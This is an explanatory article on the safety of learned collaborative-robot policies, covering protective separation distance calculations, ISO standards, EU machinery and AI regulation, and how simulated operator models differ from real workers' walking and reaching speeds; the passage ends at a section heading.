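# When Operators Move Differently from the Training Model: The Safety of Learned Cobot Policies

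## Collaborative robots, separation distances and learned policies

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm that shares a workspace with people, without a fence for at least part of the task. Factories use cobots for jobs that need both a machine's strength or repeatability and a person's dexterity and judgement. The operator is anyone who works in or enters that space. When no barrier separates them, the control system has to slow or stop the arm in time, or keep any contact gentle enough to avoid injury.

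In most cells an engineer writes the rules for when the arm moves, waits or slows down, but researchers also train such behaviour. A learned policy is a rule, found by trial and error in a simulator, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The simulator has to contain a simulated person, called the operator model. Whoever builds the simulator chooses this person's walking speed, usual routes, habits and reactions to the robot. Real operators may walk faster, or turn back halfway for a dropped screw. A mismatch is a difference of this kind that changes what happens around the robot. The danger of a mismatch depends a good deal on where in the cell the learned part sits.

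### A cell without a fence

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *RECOLL Final Report* (2020) describes one such cell, where a robot and an operator load metal parts onto pallets that then travel to machine tools. In one work cycle, each pallet carries eight small parts. The finished parts go into a box, and the robot then recognises each raw part with a camera on its gripper, picks it up and places it in the fixture. The fit is so tight that the robot needs the operator's help to insert and remove parts, so the operator enters and leaves the cell many times during the nominal 18-minute cycle. In another cycle, which lasts five minutes, the robot supports a single 15 kg part while the operator screws and unscrews pieces of the fixture, and the two are in physical contact for much of that time.

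A laser scanner guards the cell, and the robot stops when it detects a person within 0.5 m, except during steps that require the two to be closer. Before the trials, the engineers wrote a task model listing the regions that the robot and operator should occupy during each action. Although nothing in this cell was learned, the task model was a model of the operator, and it fitted badly. Operators were free to come and go, and the team could find no regular pattern in the regions they occupied. In four of the thirty runs, an operator entered at an unexpected moment, with what the report calls a contact situation that the task model had excluded. This is only one demonstration cell, and the camera data did not always show clearly what had happened. But the model failed within a few hours of recording, even though the engineers had written it for this task.

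### Two ways to protect the operator

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as a product, and part 2 covers the finished application and its cell. New editions of both parts appeared in 2025. The detailed rules for sharing space with people used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that ISO 10218 has since incorporated it.

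The older specification had four modes of collaboration. With a safety-rated monitored stop, the arm stands still while a person is in the shared space. With hand guiding, it moves only as the operator steers it. A policy has little to decide in either of these modes. It has much to decide in the other two modes, which are speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting, because in both the arm moves by itself near a person.

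Speed and separation monitoring prevents contact between the robot and the operator. The system tracks the distance between them and slows or stops the arm to keep them at least a minimum distance apart, called the protective separation distance. When the operator walks away, the arm may resume automatically.

Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard it can be. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi, 2022) describes the resulting speed limit, which depends on the robot's mass and shape and on tables of the greatest force and pressure that a contact may exert. An engineer has to consider both transient contact, where the arm bumps a hand that is free to recoil, and quasi-static contact, where it presses the hand against something fixed. The workpiece counts as part of the robot, so the speed limit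 has to account for a 15 kg part in the gripper as well as the arm.

A cell may well need both protections. In the pallet cell, a half-metre stop zone makes sense while the robot fetches parts, but not while the robot and operator are seating a part together. The two protections also depend on different facts about the operator. For power and force limiting, the main ones are which part of the body the robot can hit and whether that part can move away, although a hand moving towards the arm adds to the speed of the impact. For separation monitoring, by far the most important is how fast the operator can approach the robot.

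### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as a sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The calculated values in the table use settings Parma and colleagues gave their safety controllers for a UR10e, a mid-sized cobot arm: an operator speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, a robot deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a fixed allowance of 0.25 m. The arm is assumed to be moving towards the operator at 1 m/s.

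| Term | Meaning | Worked value |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the operator covers before the robot is at rest | 0.88 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers during its reaction time, before it starts to brake | 0.15 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.20 m |
| $C$ | Intrusion distance: how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensed zone before the sensor registers it | 0.25 m, together with $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ |
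| $Z_d$ | Error in the measured position of the operator | included in $C$ |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the position of the robot | included in $C$ |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 1.48 m |

The operator keeps walking while the system reacts and while the arm brakes. At constant speed, then,

$$S_h = v_h\,(T_r + T_s)$$

where $v_h$ is the operator's speed towards the robot, $T_r$ is the reaction time, from the moment the sensor could register the person until the stop command, and $T_s$ is the stopping time, from the stop command until the arm is at rest. If the arm moves at speed $v_r$ and brakes with constant deceleration $a_s$, then $T_s = v_r/a_s$. With one allowance $C$ for all the uncertainties, this gives the form that Faroni and colleagues use:

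$$S_p = v_h\left(T_r + \frac{v_r}{a_s}\right) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a_s} + C$$

In the example, the arm needs 0.4 s to brake. The operator therefore walks for 0.55 s and covers 0.88 m, about three fifths of the required distance. A faster arm requires more separation because it travels further before it stops and takes longer to stop, which gives the operator more time to approach. At a robot speed of 0.5 m/s, the required distance drops to about 0.94 m.

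A controller usually needs the equation the other way round, since it has measured the distance $S$ and wants the highest speed it may command:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{b^2 + 2a_s\,(S - C - v_h T_r)} - b, \qquad \text{with } b = v_h + a_s T_r$$

With the same settings, the arm's permitted speed is about 0.56 m/s when an operator is 1 m away and practically zero when the operator is half a metre away.

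Now suppose the operator is in a hurry and walks at 2 m/s. The system still starts to brake at 1.48 m because its settings use 1.6 m/s, a conventional walking speed from safety standards. The operator covers 1.10 m and the robot 0.35 m before the arm stops, which leaves 3 cm between them. The faster walking speed uses up all but those 3 cm of the allowance for sensing errors. Above roughly 2.05 m/s, the operator reaches the arm while it is still moving, even if every sensor is perfect. So a certified protection also contains an operator model, which consists of a single walking speed.

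The protection can also slow the work severely. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work beside recorded human movements. Under a conventional separation rule, the arm ran on average at 15% of its planned pace and completed 41 laps of its task. One of their own controllers, which could leave the planned path to get around the person, completed 994. The conventional rule was the baseline their methods had to beat, and a less crowded cell would no doubt show a smaller gap. But slowdowns this large explain why engineers want a robot that arranges its work so that the stop seldom triggers, and why they turn to learning to achieve this.

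### What a learned policy is

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, using a numerical score. At each step the learner observes a state, such as the positions of the arm and the operator and the number of parts still to load. It then picks an action, such as "fetch the next part", "wait" or a velocity for each joint, and receives a reward. The reward might be a point for each part in its fixture, with a deduction for every second of standstill or every breach of the separation distance. An episode is a run from a defined start to a defined end, here one full pallet.

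The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

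$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The transition rule $P$ describes both the arm, whose masses, motors and brakes the manufacturer has measured, and the operator's next action, which the simulator's designer has had to assume. The expectation in the formula is taken only over this assumed $P$. If simulated operators never turn back after leaving the pallet, a policy loses no reward by swinging the arm through the space behind them, so training does not discourage it. The Markov condition is also a strong assumption about people, because an operator whose pace depends on the last six hours of work satisfies it only if the state contains some information about those hours.

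Nobody would train such a policy from scratch beside a real person, because its early actions are close to random and training takes many episodes. Ten thousand pallets at 18 minutes each would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days without a break. So the designer trains the policy in simulation and transfers the finished version to the real arm, along with whatever it has learned about simulated people.

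### Where learning can sit in the cell

The least risky arrangement puts the learned component in a scheduler, which decides which part to fetch next or whether to wait. A certified separation monitor limits the arm's speed regardless of the scheduler's decision. The planner by Faroni and colleagues has this structure but is not learned. It divides the workspace into small cubes, assigns each a probability that the operator occupies it, and looks for the path with the shortest expected duration, including safety slowdowns. Because the operator's future velocity is so hard to predict, they set it to zero for planning in their experiments. This is tolerable because the speed limit during execution does not depend on the plan. A wrong operator model therefore mostly causes delays, as when the arm detours around someone who is absent or takes a short cut and has to stop.

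"Mostly" needs qualifying, because a scheduler that keeps sending the arm to where the operator is will trigger the separation monitor more often, and the monitor also relies on an assumed walking speed. Stops carry risks as well. In the pallet cell, some errors required a reset of the whole cell, and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme rated these as the most dangerous for the operator, because the robot could be stopped with a load in a place the operator might enter.

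A learned motion policy can also work at a lower level, commanding the arm's velocity or acceleration directly. A safety layer, such as a shield or control barrier function, then checks each command and changes or blocks it if necessary before it reaches the motors. If the operator model is wrong, the policy proposes motions that are unsafe around the real person, and the layer can catch them only to the extent that its own prediction of the person is accurate. For example, the barrier function of Parma and colleagues assumes that the operator's acceleration stays constant over the braking time, and relies on the 0.25 m allowance and 500 updates a second to compensate for the error. If the policy and the layer share an assumption, such as the same top walking speed, both fail when an operator walks faster than that. A correction can also make the arm swerve off its path and hit fixed equipment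 or confuse the person it is avoiding.

The riskiest arrangement makes the learned component itself the safety function. A neural network might estimate the operator's speed from camera images and pass it to the separation formula, or predict where the operator will be and release the arm accordingly. This is attractive because assuming a fixed speed of 1.6 m/s reduces the work the arm can do. But no lower layer of the system can correct the network's errors. Suppose the network was trained mostly on unhurried people and estimates 1.0 m/s for an operator walking at 1.6 m/s. With the settings of the worked example, the system then maintains 1.15 m of separation when it needs 1.48 m, and the operator touches the arm just before it comes to rest. That contact would be slow, at about 0.12 m/s, provided that sensing errors have not used up the 0.25 m. A larger misjudgement of speed would mean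 a faster impact.

### The law on learned safety functions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has specific rules for this last arrangement. It replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must apply it from 20 January 2027, according to a guide by Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A learned speed estimate that sets the separation distance easily fits this definition, while a scheduler above a certified stop arguably does not.

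Most machinery does not necessarily need an outside assessment before the manufacturer can sell it. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that do, two of which concern machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The other is machinery with such systems built in, if the systems have not been sold separately.

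The regulation's 38 definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that stopped learning before delivery. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training and remains after training ends. This opinion has no official standing, and the ordinary meaning of the term suggests otherwise, since fixed weights do not evolve. A manufacturer who assumed that the term excludes such policies would still be taking a considerable risk, because if that assumption were wrong, the product would have skipped a compulsory assessment.

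The European Union requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. The system must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, the manufacturer must be able to produce those data for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. For control systems in general, the manufacturer must fix the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and the rules prohibit changes during a learning phase that could create a hazard. The requirement that "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations" bears directly on mismatch between operators and the training model. After the pallet cell, it would be hard to argue that an operator walking in at the wrong moment is unforeseeable.

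The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, was originally going to impose its duties for high-risk systems on such machinery directly. In July 2026 an amending regulation, often called the AI Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex, so most of those duties can now apply to machines only through the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, concludes that in principle a manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A cell that goes on sale in the spring of 2027 may therefore face the outside assessment and the duties on self-evolving control systems well before the AI-specific requirements exist.

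The same amendment narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. It excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The scheduler therefore seems to be excluded. The filtered motion policy is harder to classify. If its safety layer stops every dangerous command, a failure of the policy endangers nobody. But a failure can endanger people if the layer relies on the same assumption about the operator as the policy, and the legal classification then depends on an engineering question about operator models.

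The duties that the Commission has to carry over include quality criteria for the data sets used to train, validate and test a model. Those criteria suit a network trained on camera images of people. For a policy trained in simulation, the closest equivalent to a data set of people is the operator model, and it is not clear that a few lines of code setting a walking speed and a list of routes would count as a data set.

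## What a simulated operator assumes

An operator model includes more than a walking speed and a list of routes. Anyone who builds one makes at least seven assumptions, some without noticing.

Speed and acceleration determine how soon the operator can reach the arm. A simulated operator who walks at one constant speed also starts, stops and turns instantly, unlike a real person. The route determines which parts of the workspace the operator passes through, and so where the arm can work undisturbed. The model must also specify what the operator does after finishing a task, how long they pause first, and whether they ever stop partway through a task. It must also specify how the operator responds to the robot, even if they ignore it.

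Body shape matters because contact happens at the nearest part of the body. If the simulator treats the operator as a point in the middle of the torso, it leaves out an outstretched arm. The number of people is easy to overlook because a second person never enters the workspace in a one-person simulator. The last assumption concerns what information the robot has about the operator's intention. The simulator sets the simulated person's destination, so it can give it directly to the policy. In a factory, a perception system has to infer the destination from movement, or the operator has to state it.

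Some of these assumptions are explicit. The designer has written down a number or a rule, and a safety engineer can dispute it. Others are hidden in how the designer built the simulator or collected the data. Some hidden assumptions are easy to check at the real cell, while some explicit ones are nearly impossible to check there.

### An operator made of rules

For the master's thesis *Proactive Human Avoidance in Collaborative Logistics* at the Politecnico di Milano, Marzi trained a scheduler for a real packing cell in a laboratory the university shares with Camozzi Automation. A cobot arm on a rail places two types of pneumatic component into small boxes and the boxes into crates. The arm needs one gripper for components and boxes and another for crates. The operator restocks the components, boxes and empty crates, and closes the lids of full boxes. An order is complete when the robot has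 removed three full crates.

The simulated operator follows a finite state machine, which is a list of activities with rules for moving from one to the next. After each task, the operator pauses for 1.5 s and then picks one of the tasks that the state of the cell allows, each with equal probability. For example, if there is room for more type A components, the type B area is full and a full box still needs its lid, the operator is equally likely to fetch type A components or close the box. When no task is left, the operator retreats to an area beyond the robot's reach.

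The operator always walks at 0.7 m/s, less than half the 1.6 m/s that the separation formula conventionally assumes. Carrying type A components from the store to the workbench therefore takes 6.0 s every time, and walking from the crate loading point back to the store takes 14.5 s. Marzi writes that he fixed the speed for simplicity, and that a random speed would represent a real cell better but make it hard to verify that the policy had learned the right behaviour. Fixing the speed is sensible for debugging, because a strange decision is then less likely to result from an unlucky draw. But the operator walked at this same speed throughout the 750,000 decisions of training, which amount to months of simulated work.

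The constant speed also shaped what the policy observes. Its input has 63 numbers, of which 45 describe the components, boxes and crates, and 7 describe the robot. The other 11 describe the operator's position relative to the gripper, the distance between them, and the operator's current goal as one of eight categories, such as a work area or a storage area. The input omits the operator's speed, which would be redundant when constant because position and goal already determine when the operator arrives. If speeds varied, the policy could not distinguish a slow operator from a fast one at the same spot with the same goal, so it would treat them alike. Varying the speed in training could then teach it only general caution, unless the designer also added speed to the observations.

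Marzi names the known goal as a primary limitation. In a physical cell, the perception system would have to infer the goal from the operator's past movement, and someone walking along the corridor might be heading for either the store or the workbench.

Even if the policy knows the operator's current goal exactly, that information is soon out of date. The robot's tasks take from 20 s for a gripper change to 25.7 s for moving a component, and the policy cannot interrupt them. The only exception is waiting, which ends early when the operator is more than 1.7 m away. During one such task, the operator can deliver components in 6 s, pause, and start another errand that the policy could not have known about. The policy therefore has to predict the operator's next choice, and in training the options were always equally likely. A real operator who always closes boxes before fetching components is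 more predictable than the simulated one, but the policy has learned probabilities that are wrong for that person.

The reward strongly discourages close encounters. The policy earns 0.75 for each useful move and 15 for finishing the order. It loses 0.01 for every second that passes, another 0.02 for every second of waiting, and 10 for a breach of the safe distance. The penalty for one breach equals the penalty for about five and a half minutes of waiting. A breach also ends the training episode, so the policy never learns what to do afterwards. In a working cell, the order continues after a breach, and the policy does not decide again until the robot has finished its current task. The situation may look ordinary by then, but if the operator is still right beside the arm, the policy has to choose in a situation where training episodes always ended.

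As a baseline, Marzi trained a greedy scheduler without the proximity penalty. It completed an order in 24.3 minutes on average, with 19.8 safety halts. The policy trained with the penalty took 26.7 minutes and caused 0.5 halts. It had learned to wait while the operator was at the bench or to work at the other end, and it changed grippers to suit the free side.

This is a large reduction in halts for 10% more time, but all the tests were in simulation, with the same kind of operator the policy had trained with, and none varied the operator's speed. Marzi also reports only averages, without their spread. The greedy scheduler finished sooner despite its halts, so the main argument for the slower policy is that it makes the operator's work smoother and more predictable. That is plausible, but no one has yet tested it with a real person. Marzi relied on separation monitoring rather than the policy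 to guarantee safety. The monitoring slows the arm when the operator is within 1.5 m and stops it within 0.5 m.

The speed, the pause and the equal odds are explicit assumptions that someone with a stopwatch and a tally sheet could check in a few shifts. The assumption about how the operator responds to the robot is implicit. The robot's work affects Marzi's operator only through the stock, since a full staging area removes a task from the list. No rule makes the operator stop for a moving arm or walk around it, and someone would have to watch people beside the real robot to find out whether that matters. Marzi used Tecnomatix Process Simulate, a Siemens industrial simulator that can animate detailed human figures, but he replaced the figure with a cube to speed up training, so the simulation doesn't show movements such as leaning over the bench to close a lid.

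### Replaying recorded people

Designers can record human movements instead of inventing them. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) presents a simulator with eight tasks for training robots near people, including handing over an object, lifting one together and hammering. A motion-capture system recorded people performing each task with the relevant objects, producing 8 to 15 recordings per task. Each training episode replays one of these at random, with a slightly altered starting position and orientation.

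A recording cannot wait for a robot that is late, which is awkward in a handover. Thumm and his co-authors therefore marked idle phases in the recordings. When the replay reaches one, the simulator stops advancing steadily and shows the moment

$$t_A = t_I + \sum_{i=1}^{D} u_i \sin\big(\omega_i\,(t - t_I)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time since the start, $t_I$ is the start of the idle phase, and the amplitudes $u_i$ and frequencies $\omega_i$ are random. The recording runs a little forwards and backwards, so that the person seems to shift about while waiting. Once the robot has achieved its sub-goal, for example by handing over the object, the replay moves on.

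The recorded person responds only to the robot's progress in the task. Thumm and colleagues describe no response to the way the arm moves. If the policy swings the arm close past the person's head, the recording continues unchanged. A policy trained this way cannot learn that fast movements make people step back or hesitate.

The recordings have real accelerations and real bodies, which Marzi's cube lacks. But no one has to specify a walking speed when using them. The speed is whatever the recorded people chose, so a safety engineer will not find this assumption in the settings. Anyone with the files can still check it fairly easily by measuring the recorded speeds and comparing them with measurements from the factory.

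With so few recordings, a policy might memorise them. Thumm and colleagues tested for this on the lifting task, which depends heavily on the person's motion. They trained on seven of its nine recordings, tested on the other two, and repeated this with five different splits. Rewards and success rates were only slightly lower on the unseen recordings, and they concluded that memorisation was not a significant problem. However, the test shows only that the policy worked on two more recordings of the same task from the same collection. It did not deliberately include someone who lifts much faster or lets go halfway. As in Marzi's cell, the policy was not responsible for safety, which a separate shield handles in the simulator.

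### Probabilities set by hand

Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, used a much coarser model of the operator. They modelled a cell at a British company where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work together. They wanted a safety controller that decides when to stop the machines, switch to a slower mode and resume. They represented the whole cell as a Markov decision process and used a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such a model, to search for the best controller rather than training one by trial and error.

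The model records the operator's position only as one of four locations: at the table, at the shared workbench, in the cell or at the welding spot. It assumes a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell knowing that the robot and welder are active, and a 5% chance that the range finder fails to detect the entry. If the hazard goes undetected, or the controller reacts too late, the chance of a mishap is 20%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly one mishap from an undetected hazard per thousand opportunities to enter. If operators actually enter three times as often, that rate triples.

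Gleirscher and Calinescu state these percentages explicitly and call them "best guesses", because they could not collect data from an industrial application. A log from the cell's sensors could replace the 10% with a measured value within weeks. The 20% is much harder to check, since a factory should never have enough accidents to estimate it.

A model with four locations has no walking speed, so it can only assume that the arm stops before the operator reaches it. Gleirscher and Calinescu gave the controller's reactions priority over the operator's next move because such a controller is usually much faster than a person. That is true of the electronics, but the arm in the earlier worked example needed another 0.4 s to brake after the stop command, and a person covers a fair distance in that time.

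The model also leaves some of the operator's decisions open, and the search chooses these together with the controller's. In the largest model, with seven kinds of hazardous event, the chance of avoiding an accident from a hazardous state was 100% when the search rewarded only actions by the controller. When it rewarded productivity instead, the average fell to 72%, and from at least one state an accident was certain. The assumed percentages had not changed, but the search no longer favored decisions that avoided accidents, whether the controller's or the operator's. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that a controller verified this way is safe only relative to the assumed decisions of the people and machines around it. They defend assuming a "friendly" environment on the grounds that occupational safety assumes trained operators who make mistakes but do not act maliciously. They had not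 yet tried the controller in the cell.

### Models fitted to observed work

A designer can also learn from a working cell instead of a simulated person. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained a neural network to predict how much the safety system would slow the robot down. The network takes the positions and goals of the robot and the operator as input and estimates the average slowdown over about the next 14 s. A scheduler then picks the available task with the smallest predicted slowdown.

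The study collected about 90 minutes of data from a real packing cell while the robot chose its tasks at random. In later tests with a real operator, the scheduler cut the average task time from 24.7 s under random choice to 18.6 s. Always choosing the box furthest from the operator's current position took 24.5 s, hardly better than random, because the operator moved around so much. Each method ran for only about 25 minutes, but the scheduler also did best in a second version of the task with 180 choices per method. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than Marzi's simulation, although it concerns efficiency and not the risk of contact.

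The operator pressed a button at the start of each operation, which signalled their intention to the robot explicitly. For longer plans, Faroni and colleagues had to guess what the operator would do next, so they drew future goals with equal probability, as Marzi had. They also assumed that the operator spends most of the time near the current goal. The planner that used these guesses took 20.3 s per task, slightly longer than the simple scheduler, though they attribute this partly to the planner's short computing time.

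The network has no input for the operator's speed either, so it has learned the average effect of whatever pace the operator kept during those 90 minutes. A companion paper, *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025), compared several networks in simulation. Two had a memory of earlier inputs, which could in principle let them work out speed from successive positions. Their squared errors were at least eight times those of the networks without memory, probably because the data set was too small. A humanoid robot on wheels stood in for the operator. Its route and end point varied at random from run to run, but the paper mentions no variation in speed.

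Another hidden assumption is that the operator will keep behaving as they did during data collection, when the robot chose its actions at random. Once the robot starts keeping out of the way, the operator may well move more freely or stop looking up, and the data will then no longer match conditions in the cell.

A fitted model's output is easy to check. The robot's controller reports the actual speed reduction, so an engineer can compare it with the prediction after every task and retrain the network if the error grows. A growing error would show that some assumption had failed but not which one, and that assumption might not concern the operator. In the companion paper's simulation, position errors of around 5 cm increased the networks' squared error about sixfold, although the typical error was still under five percentage points of speed. A mistake about the safety system did more harm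 in another simulation, where the scheduler lost two thirds of the time it had saved over random choice because its network had learned from distance thresholds that were 20% too large. Neither paper reports a comparable test with an operator who works differently from the one in the data, but Faroni and colleagues say that the method assumes a certain repeatability in human work and suits structured tasks best.

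### The same seven assumptions in four models

| Assumption | Marzi | Thumm and colleagues | Gleirscher and Calinescu | Faroni and colleagues, real cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | Constant 0.7 m/s | As recorded | None | As in 90 minutes of work |
| Route | Between fixed zones | As recorded, with a varied start | Moves among four locations | As observed |
| Next task and timing | Equal odds after a 1.5 s pause | Fixed by the recording, with idle phases | Set percentages and open choices | Operator's own choice; equal odds in longer plans |
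| Response to the robot | Only through stock levels | Waits for the robot's sub-goal | Leaves the area after a stop | Whatever occurred in the data |
| Body shape | Cube | Moving human figure | None, only a location | One central point |
| Number of people | One | One | One | One |
| Robot's knowledge of intention | Exact current goal | None, only body positions | None, only sensed location | Current task, by button |

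The row with the same entry throughout is the easiest to check, by counting the people who enter the cell in a week. If a second person comes in, it is not obvious what position any of these policies should receive as the operator's. An engineer could feed in the nearest person's position, but that input would jump whenever the other person became the nearest, which never happened in training.

The assumption about how operators respond to the robot is the hardest to check before installation. Only the fitted model can include real reactions to a moving arm, and only from the people present during data collection. Checking the other three models would require observing operators beside the finished robot while it runs a policy that the designer trained without those observations.

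## How real operators move and behave

Speed is the easiest of the seven assumptions to look up. ISO 13855, a general safety standard for machinery, uses a person's approach speed to determine how far a light curtain, laser scanner or start button must be from a hazard. If ISO 13855 conflicts with a standard for one kind of machine, such as ISO 10218 for robots, the more specific standard takes precedence.

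### The standard speeds

Pilz's *Safety distance* lists the two values as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a moving hand. For a light curtain, the engineer starts with the hand speed. If the resulting distance is more than 500 mm, the engineer recalculates with 1.6 m/s but may not go below 500 mm, according to Keyence's *Light Curtain Installation and Safety Distance (Minimum Distance)*. Suppose the machine stops 0.3 s after someone breaks the curtain, and the engineer must add 88 mm for fingers that slip between the beams. The first calculation gives 688 mm and the second 568 mm, so the curtain goes 568 mm from the hazard. The rule makes sense because a person can reach across half a metre with just a hand, but has to move their whole body from further away.

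Robots often have camera systems or three-dimensional scanners instead of a light curtain. For these, DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, uses an approach speed of 1.6 m/s.

The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2010 edition but kept both speeds. DGUV still calculates with 1.6 m/s under the new edition, and Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* still lists 2.0 m/s. Most of the changes are to the distances the engineer adds, for example to allow for an arm reaching under the sensed zone or for errors in the sensor's measurements.

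For cobots, the main addition is a dynamic separation distance, which can change while the robot moves. The standard has one calculation for a known direction of approach and another for an unknown one. In *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025), Markus Erdorf, a safety consultant at the sensor maker Leuze, describes this part as intended for the future and warns that the more exact calculations give users of the standard more responsibility. Relying on a known direction also adds an assumption about the operator, who may turn round.

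It is less clear what data the speeds are based on. Both editions describe them as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The German summary of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) says the values have proved themselves over a long period, while the French summary says they were timed ("chronométrées"). Only the French wording implies that the speeds were measured, and it looks like a mistranslation. The 2024 edition does add an annex that explains its formulae and values.

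The 1.6 m/s figure has a better documented history as a hand speed in the United States. In *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, Garnett, Davis and colleagues trace it to experiments that Löbl published in Berlin in 1935. He timed five men over 79 trials as they released the levers of a simulated press and reached for a target. The fastest speed was 1.58 m/s, which Löbl took to be about the limit of the human hand. The US workplace regulator OSHA adopted the rounded figure for presses in 1974, and standards bodies later applied it to robots. ISO uses the same number as a walking speed, but it is uncertain whether that has the same origin.

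### Why people can exceed a standard speed

ISO excludes running, jumping and falling from the standard, and notes that such approaches can be faster than the speeds it specifies. The arm in the earlier worked example needs 0.55 s to react and stop. In that time, someone jogging at 3 m/s covers 1.65 m, which is more than the protective separation distance of 1.48 m. Protecting this person would require 2.25 m, and few cells have that much room to spare.

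A standard speed is therefore a compromise between protection and practicality. Jensen's *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation* describes this for presses, where the safe distance between the start buttons and the die is the assumed hand speed multiplied by the time the press needs to close. Researchers had concluded that 3.0 m/s would protect every operator. But assuming that speed would put the buttons so far from the die that operators would have to lean forward in every cycle, and some with shorter arms could not reach the die at all. Jensen compares this with fall protection rules, which apply from heights between 4 and 15 feet depending on the organisation, although people also die in lower falls.

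*Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* (Jensen and Stobbe, 2016) argues that an average would be a poor basis for the compromise, since about half of all operators are faster. In its tests of nine students, hand speed also varied with the position of the buttons.

### How fast a hand can reach

Many presses start only when the operator pushes two buttons at once, which keeps both hands out of the die. An operator who then notices a crooked part may let go and reach in. Safety researchers call this largely reflexive movement an after-reach. It is the closest well-measured equivalent to someone standing beside a cobot and suddenly reaching towards it.

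In the 1980s, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) tested 60 operators from two machine shops on a press simulator with a moving ram. The simulator could kick the workpiece out of place to provoke a reach. Each operator made four reaches from buttons at shoulder height and four from buttons at waist height. The original analysis used only each person's fastest reach, but Jensen later analysed all 480.

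Garnett and colleagues used motion-capture cameras to test 60 students aged 19 to 30. The students practised first, then reached three times from each height after a countdown. The press was a padded wooden mock-up with no moving parts.

| Hand speed in m/s | Operators, shoulder height | Operators, waist height | Students, shoulder height | Students, waist height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.91 | 0.72 | 2.18 | 1.24 |
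| 90th percentile | 1.68 | 1.52 | 2.68 | 1.45 |
| 95th percentile | 2.14 | 1.88 | 2.83 | 1.51 |
| Fastest | 3.16 | 3.63 | 3.56 | 1.93 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Jensen counted every reach while Garnett and colleagues averaged each student's three reaches. Even so, both studies contradict Löbl's supposed limit. From shoulder height, between 5% and 10% of the operators' reaches were faster than the 2.0 m/s that ISO uses for hands, and about 70% of the students averaged more than that. The students were young, prepared and in no danger, so they could be expected to be quick. The operators' median is probably closer to ordinary work, but a safety distance has to allow for the fastest reaches, and the fastest in the table was a machine operator's.

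Garnett and colleagues removed the fastest man at each height as a statistical outlier before calculating the percentiles. The 3.56 m/s in the table is the value they removed. Leaving him out gives a better estimate of the typical student, but a safety engineer needs to know about him.

Button height matters because it affects how the hand leaves the button. From waist height, the hand has to move backwards off the button and turn before it can reach. From shoulder height, it goes straight to the target with some help from gravity. An operator beside a cobot usually has no buttons to release. For free hands, *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (Garnett, 2017) concluded that protecting 95% of people aged 20 to 30 would require assuming a hand speed of 3.5 to 3.9 m/s. That is almost double the ISO value, though a lower speed could probably be assumed for older workers.

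These studies report speed rather than acceleration, but simple mechanics gives a lower bound. A hand that starts at rest and covers a distance $d$ at an average speed $\bar v$ must at some point accelerate at

$$a \ge \frac{2\bar v^2}{d}$$

or more. If the reach is no longer than an arm, about 0.85 m, the median student at shoulder height needed at least 11 m/s². The robot in the worked example brakes at 2.5 m/s². Such a reach is also ballistic, which means that it runs its course without correction once it has begun. An operator who sees the robot arm coming halfway through the reach may be unable to pull back in time.

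When a hand is 0.85 m from the cobot, the separation formula with the earlier settings permits the arm to move at about 0.41 m/s, and the arm needs 0.31 s to react and stop. If the hand moves toward the arm at 2.0 m/s, the arm stops 12 cm from it. At 3.5 m/s, the hand touches the arm after 0.22 s, while the arm is still moving at about 0.24 m/s. Most of the impact would come from the hand's speed, which no robot controller can reduce.

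### Reaching and walking as separate problems
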